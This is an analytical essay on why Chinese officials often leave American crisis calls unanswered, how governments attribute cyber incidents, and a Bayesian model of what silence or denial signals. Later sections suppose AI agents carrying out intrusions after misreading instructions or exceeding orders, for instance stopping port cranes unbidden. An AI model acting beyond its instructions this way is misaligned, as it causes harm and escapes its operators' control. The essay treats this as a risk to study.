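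The two governments had been trying to finish the memorandum on preventing military incidents before Shenzhen. A Russian magazine article of 15 November, Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), summarises a South China Morning Post report in which unnamed sources blamed the slow progress on divisions inside the US administration. If the sources were right, Washington had not yet settled what it wanted to sign, even though it had asked Beijing for better military channels for decades.

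## Why calls to Beijing go unanswered in a crisis

A signed memorandum would not by itself make Chinese officials answer the phone. American officials urgently wanted to reach their Chinese counterparts in five well-known cases since 1999, not counting the unanswered calls of August 2022. The contact worked as Washington hoped in only one.

| Case | American attempt | Chinese response | Outcome |
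|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, May 1999 | Clinton tried the presidential line on 9 May | Jiang took a call on 14 May | Washington apologised and paid compensation; Beijing rejected its explanation |
| Air collision, April 2001 | The ambassador began calling that morning | First meeting about 12 hours later | China released the American crew after 11 days |
| Drone seizure, 2016 | A radio request to return the drone | The Chinese ship acknowledged it, then ignored it | China later returned the drone |
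| Fear of a US attack, 2020–21 | Milley called on 30 October | Li took the call, and Beijing asked for another | No clash followed |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Austin called within hours of the shoot-down | Wei declined | No substantive talk between defence chiefs until April 2024 |

### Four failures

On 8 May 1999, Beijing time, American bombers taking part in NATO's air war against Yugoslavia struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo writes in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (2008) that China's leaders met the same morning, believed the attack was deliberate and agreed on conditions for the United States to meet. When Bill Clinton tried the presidential hotline on 9 May, according to Wu, the Chinese side declined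 to arrange the call.

Time's *Collateral Damage* reports that the American ambassador, James Sasser, was still trapped in his embassy by a mob 34 hours after the bombing, and that none of his Beijing contacts picked up the phone either. He eventually woke China's ambassador in Washington to ask for more police. Days later, a reporter asked whether Jiang Zemin, China's president, was ready to take Clinton's call. The White House spokesman, Joe Lockhart, answered, "The phone has not rung," and said Clinton had sent a diplomatic note.

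On 13 May Jiang agreed, through his ambassador, to talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis 'Crucial Test'*, and the two presidents spoke the next day. Stanley Roth, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, called the delay "inexplicable" in testimony published by the USC US-China Institute as *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999). Wu Xinbo's chronology makes it fairly easy to explain. On 10 May Beijing had demanded an apology, an investigation, publication of the results and punishment of those responsible. Clinton apologised in public that day and signed a book of condolence on 13 May, the day Jiang agreed to talk. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' record of the call, *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), Jiang acknowledged the apology and pressed for the investigation.

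The refused call probably did less harm than it seemed to, because Washington's explanation reached Beijing by other routes within a day and Beijing did not believe it. In June a presidential envoy brought the results of the American investigation, and the Chinese government still found the idea of a mistaken bombing unacceptable, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. China did accept $4.5 million for the casualties and $28 million for the building.

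On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese base with 24 people on board. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, began calling the foreign ministry that morning, a Sunday, and heard nothing until about nine in the evening. According to an embassy recollection in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), nobody was at the ministry, and most of the leadership was out of town planting trees for Arbor Day.

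The officials who did come to work had poor information. In The Wire China's oral history *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), Admiral Dennis Blair, who then led US forces in the Pacific, recalls what he learned at a later seminar in Beijing. Five reports had gone up from Hainan, including one each from the navy, the army commander and the governor, and all five differed. Chinese participants confirmed to him that officials had not worked out what to do. In *Eleven Days Part II* (2026), a US consular officer who went to Hainan recalls that local officials told him they had no telephone line to Beijing.

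According to George W. Bush's memoir, as cited in The Wire China's *What happens when communication channels … break down?* (2021), he tried to telephone Jiang about a dozen times. Wu Xinbo, writing before the memoir appeared, faults Bush for making public demands when he could have contacted Jiang privately. If each man accurately described what he saw, the private attempts failed so completely that Wu, a well-connected Chinese scholar, never heard of them.

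Both governments privately concluded that no one had ordered the collision. Blair told the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that a junior pilot had acted on his own reading of official propaganda, and CIA analysts gave the White House a similar explanation. China's leaders also decided early on that it was an accident, according to Wu Xinbo. They still held the crew for eleven days, until Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance. Knowing that no one had ordered the collision removed the fear of a planned attack, but the two governments still disagreed about who was to blame.

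Less is known about a 2016 incident in which a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone. Freeman and McFarland write that the Chinese ship acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return and then ignored them. Nobody seems to have used the Defense Telephone Link.

Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reported that in February 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin used the hotline to try to reach Chinese Defense Minister Wei Fenghe within hours of the US shooting down a Chinese balloon. Wei declined the call, and his ministry complained that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Joe Biden asked many times to speak to Xi Jinping during the incident but never did, according to Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's China analysis in 2001.

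### The calls that worked

General Mark Milley's calls to General Li Zuocheng had several advantages that the other attempts lacked, including that Milley knew what Li was afraid of. He told the Senate that intelligence had shown the Chinese were worried about an American attack (Rev, *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*, 2021). The Pentagon had also heard this from participants in Track 2 talks, where retired officers and scholars can pass on a fear that their government would be embarrassed to admit. Knowing about this fear gave Milley something specific to deny in 2020. One such forum, the U.S.-China Military-to-Military Initiative, brings together retired generals and admirals from both countries.

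The two men also knew each other. CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021) lists earlier calls between them in December 2019 and April 2020. No incident had occurred, so nobody had died and no official in Beijing had to find out what a pilot had done. The public didn't know about the calls, so Li could talk without looking weak.

One success is not enough to tell which of these many advantages mattered most. Fear is the most likely, because the Chinese side asked for the second conversation. It made the request on 31 December, an American official held a preliminary call on 6 January, and Milley and Li spoke on 8 January, eight days after the request. The New Year holiday may account for some of the wait, but even frightened officers on good terms with their counterpart did not speak to him quickly.

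### Seatbelts for speeders

Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese suspicion that hotlines make American forces bolder. On this view, a captain or pilot who can rely on a phone call to smooth over a collision will sail or fly closer to China. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, thinks Chinese leaders particularly fear encouraging "close range surveillance activities near China."

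The events of 2001 support this. American surveillance flights had increased to four or five a week, about fifty miles off the coast, and Jiang used the crisis to demand that they stop. Tang Jiaxuan, China's foreign minister at the time, complains in his memoir that Washington had ignored repeated protests (Tang (2009), in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident between China and the United States*). A dislike of American surveillance might also explain the silence over the underwater drone. But it has little to do with the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, or with the 2023 incident, when a Chinese balloon was in American airspace. The suspicion better explains why Beijing resists building a dependable line than why officials don't answer calls on an existing one.

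### Silence as pressure

Refusing a call can also be a way of bargaining. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure". Haenle heard a related argument from Chinese experts in 2021. The PLA wants to deter American operations near China, and some of the experts think contact weakens that deterrence if it makes the Americans less uncertain.

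This explanation closely fits 1999, when Jiang came to the telephone only after Clinton had apologised. It also fits most of the 2001 crisis, when the Chinese position was, in Wu Xinbo's translation, "you apologize, we release the crew members". It can even fit 2020, when the uncertainty was frightening Beijing.

But Chinese leaders do not always prefer uncertainty. During the missile exercises near Taiwan in March 1996, Beijing announced dates and locations in advance and privately assured Washington that the exercises would not extend to the small islands held by Taiwan. Beijing had planned the exercises, so it knew before the crisis began what it wanted to say, and it had good reason to worry about a misreading.

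The Jamestown Foundation concludes that Chinese leaders answer calls when they see an immediate danger of escalation and leave them unanswered when they don't. This is plausible for 2020 and 2023, but it would be risky for an American official to rely on it, because calls went unanswered on the first day of the 2001 crisis while Chinese officials were still finding out what had happened.

### Waiting for the leadership

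The simplest explanation is that no Chinese official is allowed to speak until top leaders have decided what to say. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who talks to a foreign government risks being accused of coming under foreign influence. According to Wu Xinbo, the foreign ministry handles outside contact in a crisis but may not know what the PLA has been doing, while the PLA knows more but is not allowed to talk. Chinese officials have told Wilder much the same: "Our system does not allow for that kind of free play."

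Waiting for a leadership decision explains the first twelve hours of the EP-3 crisis better than any other account. It also explains the odd exchange over the drone, since a ship's crew can confirm that it has heard a message without permission to discuss it. It explains the 1999 crisis less well, because the leadership had met and set its conditions within hours of the bombing, yet Jiang still did not speak to Clinton for six days. Officials may be silent early in a crisis because they are waiting for a decision, but later silence is often what the leadership has chosen.

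Better organisation has not solved the problem. Blair's hosts at the seminar presented a new system for managing crises, yet Austin's call in 2023 went no better than Prueher's. Xi could in principle decide faster than the collective leadership of 2001, but Jim Moriarty, then the US embassy's political counsellor, worries about who is "going to tell Xi Jinping an unpleasant truth".

### Unequal power and unsettled politics

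Hu Bo, who directs a centre for maritime strategy at Peking University, argues that Washington and Moscow could build crisis mechanisms because their forces were roughly balanced. He sees China as the weaker side, which cannot safely be as open as the United States. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University makes a similar point about nuclear forces, writing that Beijing "prioritizes building its retaliatory capability over reassurance and risk reduction" and relies on secrecy to protect that capability.

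The military inequality between the two countries is a persuasive explanation for why Beijing shares so little information, but it is much less useful for predicting whether anyone will answer a call. The inequality existed in both 2020 and 2023, and China's forces grew far stronger between 1999 and 2023 without its officials becoming noticeably easier to reach.

Many Chinese officials think Washington wrongly tries to manage the symptoms of a crisis before addressing its political causes. In 2021 a defence ministry spokesperson, Tan Kefei, said the United States should not claim to want a hotline while "boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific". According to Wu Xinbo, China's first concern during a crisis is also who was responsible, and it expects the side at fault to make the first move.

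Beijing's insistence on politics first fits 1999 very well, and the complaint about atmosphere in 2023 sounds similar. But Beijing still asked for a call in late 2020, when relations were dreadful. In 2001 it also gave up some of its principles to end the dispute over the collision. Prueher stopped arguing about who was at fault, on the advice of a visiting American scholar, and the Chinese side accepted "very sorry" instead of the formal apology it had demanded. The insistence seems to weaken once Beijing badly wants a crisis to end.

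### Neighbours, critics and American conduct

China's dealings with its neighbours suggest that its political system is not the only reason calls go unanswered. At least six hotlines connect local commanders along the disputed border with India, where the two armies have clashed. In 2024, when relations with Vietnam were good, Beijing agreed to set up a naval hotline with it. But in August 2023, during a quarrel with the Philippines, Beijing did not answer calls on an existing line. Military weakness cannot explain this, because China is far stronger than the Philippines.

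The Indian lines are the most instructive because they work despite bad relations. They connect officers who can see the same stretch of ground and have some authority over the troops on it. Hu Bo doubts American motives but still wants a line between US and Chinese theatre commanders. Liu Mei, another Chinese scholar, has called for one between the coast guards. Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at the PLA's National Defense University, has urged a return to high-level military exchanges.

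Chinese interest in managing crises is also long-standing. Zhang Tuosheng co-edited the Carnegie Endowment's *Managing Sino-American Crises* (2006), a joint study involving officials from both countries. Wu Xinbo, who draws on it heavily, criticises his own government's conduct in 2001. He writes that the foreign ministry could have taken the embassy's calls just to report that the crew was safe, and given its official position later.

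He criticises the Americans at least as harshly, and some of his complaints are fair. At a maritime safety meeting in Honolulu in May 2000, PLA officers warned that surveillance flights were coming too close to the coast, and the American side dismissed the warning. Washington then protested twice about dangerous interceptions, but Chinese pilots continued them. Both militaries had used their channels to warn of a collision, and neither changed its behaviour. The US Pacific Command published its demands within hours of the collision, before the first diplomatic meeting, and the Bush administration told officials to suspend social contacts with Chinese counterparts. Rumsfeld later imposed what amounted to an embargo on military exchanges, so Washington, like Beijing, used contact as a reward.

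### Would an answered call help?

Another telephone line to Beijing will not change who may speak on it, but some American critics overstate the case when they conclude that all this effort is wasted. *Why Military-To-Military Communication With China Won't Stop A War* (Passey, 2024) calls talk of stronger links "little more than political theater" because no Chinese officer will answer without the Party's approval. Li did take Milley's calls, though, and approval that arrives after a day can still influence a decision about retaliation that takes a week.

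Others fear that a working hotline could be worse than none. James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, told The Washington Times (2020) that China might let the Americans come to depend on a channel and then not answer it in a crisis. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, warned in the same article that someone could use spoofing or deepfakes to imitate a real person and offer false reassurance.

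Fanell's worry is a good argument against any plan that requires an answer before American forces may protect themselves, but a weaker argument against having the line. O'Hanlon's worry has become more pressing as voice imitation has improved, and it applies to genuine calls too, because an officer who knows that voices can be faked may disbelieve a true message. Codes agreed in advance can help to prove who is calling, but the caller could still be lying.

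### What to expect after an AI incident

Suppose first that an AI system on Chinese servers attacks an American hospital network, and Washington calls Beijing. The balloon incident is the nearest precedent, and most of the explanations suggest that Beijing would not answer. Officials would wait for the leadership, which would have to find out whether the system belonged to the PLA, a company or a criminal group. The leadership might receive conflicting reports, as it did from Hainan. If Washington had already accused China in public, silence would also serve as pressure. Even if Beijing did answer, secrecy about military capabilities would make it slow to hand over computer logs. Only the fear of emboldening American forces is largely irrelevant here. An unanswered call would therefore be poor evidence that Beijing had ordered the attack, because an innocent government still looking for the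 facts would behave in much the same way.

If an American AI system damaged a Chinese network, Washington would have to explain that nobody had ordered it, much as Clinton had to explain the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999. Beijing would probably refuse a leaders' call for days, because it tends to settle responsibility first and uses silence to extract an apology. Washington could still send its explanation through an ambassador or a diplomatic note, but Beijing may find an AI mistake no more convincing than the outdated map the US blamed in 1999.

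Chinese leaders who thought an American strike was imminent would have much more reason to talk, as they did in 2020. A call that restrained American forces would not embolden them, and uncertainty would not help Chinese leaders who were frightened by it. Only the need for approval from the top would still delay them.

An AI incident, such as an unexplained intrusion into China's air-defence network, could easily give Beijing reason both to demand an apology and to fear an attack. The Belgrade precedent suggests that Beijing would refuse a call, but the Milley precedent suggests that it would want one. No past case shows whether Beijing would take the call when it had both reasons, or whether its leaders could decide in the hours they might have.

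## How a government judges whether an incident was an attack

A government that cannot get an answer from the other government must still decide whether an incident was an attack. It has computer logs or radar tracks, perhaps some intercepted conversations, and its existing beliefs about its rival. From these it must work out what happened, which system or network was responsible, who controlled that system, and whether a government ordered the act. Investigators may be nearly certain which machine was responsible and still have little idea whether anyone gave an order.

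Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. Technical staff ask how an intrusion worked, analysts ask what sort of operation it belonged to, and leaders ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the leaders' level. Log files can show how an intruder got in, but they rarely reveal a motive, so leaders rely more on assumptions than technical staff do.

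### From the machine to the order

Even finding out what happened can be slow. A missile leaves a crater, but when a computer deletes a file or shuts a valve, the cause may be an attack, a software fault or a user's mistaken instruction. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) treats ruling out innocent causes as part of the investigation, though he notes that investigators often presume malice when an accident seems too unlikely. An intruder can also stay hidden. According to American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution*, the SolarWinds hackers used a software update to enter American government networks, and their campaign ran for nine months before a security company reported it.

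The damage may be hard to interpret even after someone notices it. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a cyberattack that causes a small power cut. It could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or a blunder by an intruder who was only looking around.

Lin uses a hypothetical attack to illustrate the remaining steps. An intruder in Greece takes over the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas, and uses it to break into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. Investigators can find Karen through her computer's internet address and her service provider's records, then search her computer for traces of whoever was using it. With a court order and good records, they might do this in days. But some providers keep such records only briefly, and if Karen lived in Brazil, the Americans might need the Brazilian government's permission to investigate.

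Governments can identify the source of an attack faster if they prepare. According to Lin, the United States reportedly identified North Korea as the source of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures partly with monitoring tools it had put in place beforehand. Physical incidents are usually easier to trace. Rid and Buchanan point out that Syria could recognise a raiding F-15 as Israeli from its type and flight path, without knowing who the pilot was.

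The trail from Arkansas leads to a keyboard in Greece used by George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. Computer logs alone can't establish that George was the one typing, since someone else may have stolen his password, so investigators look for habits and mistakes. According to Rid and Buchanan, the PLA officers whom the United States indicted in 2014 had allegedly set their malware to check for instructions only during Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch. In another case, a researcher linked the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, then used photos from his web album to place him at a PLA building in Shanghai.

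Working hours and language are fairly easy to fake in a false flag, an operation disguised to put the blame on someone else. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a guide to the evidence analysts use, cautions that a group's habitual methods are not conclusive on their own either. The best evidence often comes from outside the victim's computers. In the MOONLIGHT MAZE case, intruders copied files from American defence and research networks in the late 1990s. Investigators combined the logs with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings before they blamed the Russian government.

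Work of this kind takes far longer than tracing a machine. FCW (2018), a magazine about government technology, reported that officials can need months or even years to reach high confidence, citing the WannaCry and NotPetya malware attacks of 2017. In the summer of 2016, private security firms publicly blamed Russian intelligence for hacking the Democratic Party. The US government did not make its own official statement until 7 October, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, a Texas Law Review article.

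Determining whether a government ordered the act is harder still. In Lin's story, George's boss is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks before the attack, Ivan said he was having problems with some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco. Neither man mentioned hacking. An investigator who knew all of this would still have to decide whether the complaint amounted to an order, which is partly a legal and political question. *Honing Cyber Attribution* examines how some states exploit this uncertainty by delegating attacks to hackers outside government to hide their own part.

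### An AI agent at the keyboard

An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. If one carries out an intrusion, investigators can't identify it from clues that a human hacker might leave, such as regular lunch breaks or personal photos. If many groups use the same AI model, their intrusions may also resemble each other, which would make habitual methods a weaker clue.

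A more serious difficulty is that an AI agent can pursue a goal that nobody chose. Investigators presume malice when a computer does something too elaborate to be a fault. This is a good rule for human hackers, because a person can't carry out an elaborate intrusion without intending to. But an AI agent could plan and carry out the same intrusion after misreading a harmless instruction, and the victim's logs might look identical in both cases.

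The instruction the AI agent received and the record of what it did next would show whether the incident was an attack or an accident. The suspected government, or a company under its laws, probably controls the computers that hold both. The victim cannot seize those computers and would have reason to doubt copies of the evidence.

The suspected government may not know the answer either. If it ordered nothing, it may honestly reply in the first hours that it is still checking, but a guilty government can say the same.

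In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, raise the possibility that AI will make confident attribution impossible, either by helping to create weapons that are very hard to trace or by producing disinformation that hides the culprit. They also argue that a rogue AI might not respond to threats of retaliation, in which case retaliating against the country where it happened to be running would punish the wrong party and deter nobody. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, the Chinese experts Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for signs of hostile intent, as AI makes it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack.

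### How expectations fill the gaps

When evidence is this thin, officials rely on what they already expect. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) drew on an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people playing cards, some with the wrong colours, such as red spades. People needed longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Jervis argued that decision-makers also tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous.

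He added that they tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and disciplined than those states are. In the late 1880s, the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions could put Washington and Beijing in a similar position. The government responsible for it would assume that the system had followed its instructions, and the victim would assume that someone had ordered the attack.

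Jervis also thought a misperception is hardest to correct when the observer has no concept of the true explanation, and somewhat easier when the observer has the concept but doubts that it describes anything real. Officials in Washington and Beijing have heard of AI systems acting without orders, but an official who regards the idea as a convenient excuse will still need much stronger evidence to believe it than to believe that the other government ordered an attack.

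Relying on expectations to interpret an incident is not always a mistake, and some reliance is unavoidable, because nobody can interpret a log file without some theory of who might have written to it. Jervis points out that Winston Churchill interpreted each ambiguous German move to fit his existing view of Hitler, just as Neville Chamberlain did, and that Churchill's view happened to be right.

### Why defensive hacking looks like preparation for an attack

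A government can also correctly trace an intrusion to another state but mistake its purpose. Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a missile can be stored until it is needed, whereas a cyber weapon usually has to fit a particular network. Its makers must break in well beforehand, study the system and sometimes test their code on a replica. A state that wants only the option of striking in a future war will therefore start this work in peacetime. A victim that finds the intruder sees much the same thing it would see shortly before an attack.

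States also break into foreign networks to defend their own. Buchanan told Sebenius (2017) in an interview that in the 2000s the United States hacked Chinese hackers to learn who they were and how they operated, and used the information to protect its own networks. If Beijing had discovered the intrusion, it would have had little reason to believe it was defensive. Simple attacks that wipe a company's computers, such as the one on Sony, require no more access than a defensive intrusion does, so a state that broke in for defence could also do damage.

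Buchanan expects how a government interprets an intrusion to depend on how much it trusts the intruder, how important the network is and how threatening it finds intrusions in general. Two governments could therefore find the same code in the same kind of network and reach opposite conclusions.

### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine what officials believed beforehand with what they have found:

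*odds of an ordered attack after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if ordered ÷ probability of the evidence if unordered)*

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1:20 are a chance of about 5%. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that malware from a Chinese server has stopped the cranes at an American port. Analysts in Washington think they would find the pattern of traces it left in 60% of ordered attacks and 20% of unordered incidents. By their estimate, the pattern is three times as likely in an ordered attack as in an unordered incident.

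In a calm year, officials might start with odds of 1:20 that an incident was an attack. The evidence triples these to 3:20, which is a probability of 3 ÷ 23, or 13%. During a confrontation over Taiwan, they might start at 1:2, and the same evidence would raise the odds to 3:2, or 60%. Officials have reasoned correctly in both cases, and they reach different probabilities for the same malware only because they started with different odds.

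Officials can go wrong by counting their suspicion twice. Fear of an attack belongs in their starting odds, but Jervis's work suggests that it will also affect how they read the evidence. Suppose the evidence is three times as likely if the incident was ordered as if it wasn't. If officials treat it as six times as likely, their estimate in the crisis that the incident was ordered rises from 60% to 75%.

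Counting the same clue twice has a similar effect. Two independent clues with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 9 and bring the crisis estimate to 82%. But if one forger planted both the Chinese words in the code and the Shanghai working hours, they count as one clue, and the estimate should stay at 60%.

### What a denial or a silence is worth

A reply from the other government is further evidence, and so is the lack of one. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that the incident was a Chinese attack, and calls Beijing. Suppose also that an innocent government has an 80% chance of sending a denial in time and a guilty one has a 40% chance, perhaps because guilty officials worry about being caught in a lie later. A denial is then half as likely from a guilty government as from an innocent one, so it changes the odds of an attack from 3:2 to 3:4 and cuts Washington's estimate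 from 60% to 43%.

If 60% of guilty governments would leave a call unanswered, but only 20% of innocent ones would, then silence has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the estimate to 82%. Under these assumptions, silence is as strong a sign of guilt as the malware.

The record of calls to Beijing makes those assumptions look far too generous. If innocent governments stay silent 90% of the time and guilty ones 95%, the ratio for silence is only 95 ÷ 90, so silence raises the estimate from 60% to about 61%. A denial would rarely arrive, but it would still lower the estimate to 43%, because a guilty government is half as likely to send one as an innocent government is.

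When a government uses a crisis channel to ask about an incident, its suspicion falls if the other side replies and rises if it does not. On average, the channel does not make the other side look more innocent. How much suspicion rises after silence should depend on how reliably an innocent government would answer, and the caller has to know this to interpret silence correctly.

### When the evidence is good enough to retaliate

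A probability does not tell leaders what to do, because their two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let *C* be the cost of hitting an innocent state and *L* the cost of leaving a real attack unanswered, and let *p* be the probability that the attack was ordered. Retaliation carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and restraint an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Retaliation is the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which happens when:

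*p > C/(C + L)*

If retaliating against an innocent state and leaving an attack unanswered are equally bad, the threshold for retaliation is a 50% probability that the incident was an attack. If hitting an innocent state is three times worse, the threshold rises to 75%. If leaving an attack unanswered is nine times worse, the threshold falls to 10%, and even the calm-year estimate of 13% would justify retaliation.

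Jervis made the same point without the algebra. He thought leaders who overestimate hostility might not benefit from correcting this if they consider misplaced trust worse than an unnecessary arms race. This could explain why sensible officials disagree about the same evidence. They may agree on how likely it is that the incident was an attack but differ over which mistake they fear more.

The table covers 100 imaginary crises like the one at the port. The other government ordered an attack in 60 of them and is innocent in 40. Leaders retaliate unless a denial leads them to put the probability of an attack below 50%.

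| | No channel | Often answered | Rarely answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent government sends a denial | – | 80% | 10% |
| Guilty government sends a denial | – | 40% | 5% |
| Estimate after a denial | – | 43% | 43% |
| Estimate after silence | 60% (no call) | 82% | 61% |
| Innocent government hit | 40 | 8 | 36 |
| Real attack unanswered | 0 | 24 | 3 |
| Total mistakes | 40 | 32 | 39 |

The channel that officials often answer spares 32 innocent governments, but it also lets 24 guilty ones escape by lying. It prevents a net eight mistakes, compared with one for the rarely answered channel. These gains seem small because the example assumes that guilty governments deny responsibility fairly often. They would be larger if replies came with logs that the victim could check.

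The worst result comes when a caller misjudges how a channel works. Suppose leaders consider hitting an innocent state three times worse than ignoring an attack, so they retaliate only if they are more than 75% sure they were attacked. If they are 60% sure and have no channel, they hold back. If they call, get no answer and believe that innocent governments usually reply, their estimate rises to 82% and they retaliate. But if innocent governments in fact stay silent 90% of the time, these leaders will hit an innocent state in 36 of every 100 such crises. A new line to Beijing could therefore do harm if American officials wrongly expected it to work much better than the old ones.

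### Time to decide and time to reply

The calculation assumes that the reply arrives before leaders act. A call can affect their decision only if:

*decision time > attribution time + reply time*

Decision time is how long leaders think they can wait. Attribution time here is only the time they need to find out which government to call, which may require no more than locating a server. Reply time includes both the delay before anyone answers the telephone and the other government's own investigation.

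Suppose investigators need six hours to trace the malware at the port to a Chinese server, and Beijing then takes the 48 hours its protocol allows. Its answer would arrive after 54 hours, too late for leaders who feel they must act within a day but early enough for those who can wait a week to ask follow-up questions. Silence after six hours or even a day would be almost worthless as evidence, because an innocent government following its normal procedure would be silent too. Silence becomes informative only after an innocent government would probably have answered.

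Officials might persuade the caller to wait by replying within an hour that they have received the query and are investigating. This reply would not be evidence of innocence, since guilty officials could send it too. A guilty government could use the extra hours to continue its attack, so the caller's leaders would probably want the intrusion to stop in the meantime.

The accuser can shorten the reply time by sharing evidence, such as a server address and a sample of the malware, so that an innocent government knows where to look. States are reluctant to do this because evidence can expose the methods used to collect it. ORF America, a research institute in Washington, notes that the public generally does not see the evidence behind attributions, and that it is no surprise when China and Russia reject them.

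A government that reports its own AI's misbehaviour before anyone asks removes most of the delay in working out whose system was responsible and whom to call. It already knows the system is its own, as Johnson knew whose aircraft were flying towards the *Liberty*. This works only if the government notices the problem first.

AI could also change how much time leaders have. Xiao and colleagues argue that military AI may compress decision time and make escalation more likely. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) see that danger in fighting at machine speed, but they think automation can also give leaders more time by processing warnings and passing on decisions faster. Both effects are possible in the same crisis. An AI tool that traces the malware in one hour instead of six saves five hours, but this helps little if leaders then feel they have to act in two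 hours.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

Rid and Buchanan would probably object to this calculation. They insist that no routine can calculate or quantify attribution, and they warn that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight". The objection is strong because nobody has a list of comparable AI incidents that would show the evidence ratio is 3. If the true ratio could lie anywhere between 1 and 6, the crisis estimate could be anything from 33% to 75%, and an honest analyst could not tell a leader with a 50% threshold whether to retaliate.

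The formula is more useful for identifying what a decision depends on. It shows that the starting odds can matter more than the forensic evidence, and that officials should ask how an innocent government would have behaved before they draw conclusions from its silence. It also fits one of the safeguards Jervis suggested, which is to write down in advance what evidence would count against one's own theory. Before a crisis, a crisis team could estimate how often Beijing would answer a call about an incident it had nothing to do with, then consult that estimate if a call goes unanswered.

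The figures for denials probably overstate how much a denial should lower the estimate. Denials are easy to issue, and guilty governments probably issue them far more than 40% of the time. If a guilty government would issue one 90% of the time and an innocent one always would, as assumed earlier for Moscow's denial in 2016, the estimate falls only from 60% to 57%, and leaders with a 50% threshold would still retaliate.

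The formula also classifies every incident as either ordered or unordered, but some incidents fit neither category. A government might order an AI agent to explore a port's network, and the agent might stop the cranes without being told to. The government would have ordered the intrusion but not the damage, so it could truthfully deny an attack but not its involvement in the incident. The defensive intrusions Buchanan describes raise the same difficulty, and explaining one accurately would mean admitting to espionage.

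Leaders worry about looking weak, remember the last crisis, and may hear only the version of the evidence that their subordinates think they want, so they do not decide by precisely comparing expected outcomes. Rid and Buchanan recommend that senior officials probe for alternative explanations and, if the stakes are high enough, have a separate team repeat the analysis. Jervis wanted the discussion to include people who actually believed the unpopular theory. In an AI incident, that would mean assigning someone to argue that nobody had ordered it.

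The model's least realistic assumption may be that leaders must choose between retaliation and restraint. They can disconnect the port's network, put forces on alert or demand an explanation, and still retaliate a month later. Retaliating immediately would not restart the cranes. In the 100 crises above, if each mistake does 100 units of harm, waiting for a reply on the often-answered channel is worthwhile as long as the delay does less than eight units of harm. On the rarely answered channel, the delay must do less than one unit. After most cyberattacks, waiting a few days probably does little harm, and Horowitz and colleagues note that accidents between countries have often raised tensions without leading to escalation.

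Waiting is much harder if the incident threatens a country's ability to respond later. Xiao and colleagues describe how a weaker nuclear power that doubts its forces would survive a first strike could feel that it must use them before they are destroyed. An unexplained intrusion into China's early-warning network could create that fear. Chinese leaders would then have the least time to find out whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, and wrongly assuming that nobody had would seem most dangerous to them.

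## Cyberattacks carried out by AI

In early February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified US military computers that handled pay, logistics and other routine work. American forces were gathering in the Gulf for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some of the intruders' traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen, and some officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. On 25 February, about three weeks after the Air Force noticed the first intrusion, FBI agents searched the homes of two teenagers in northern California. In March, Israeli police arrested an 18-year-old who had coached them.

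Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. The timing was a coincidence, and the route of the intrusions did not show who was behind them. Officials had also overestimated the intruders' skill, since the teenagers had used a publicly known flaw that already had a fix. On 23 February, two days before the search, the UN secretary-general reached a deal with Iraq that averted the air strikes. If those talks had failed, American leaders could have gone to war believing that Iraq had already attacked their computers.

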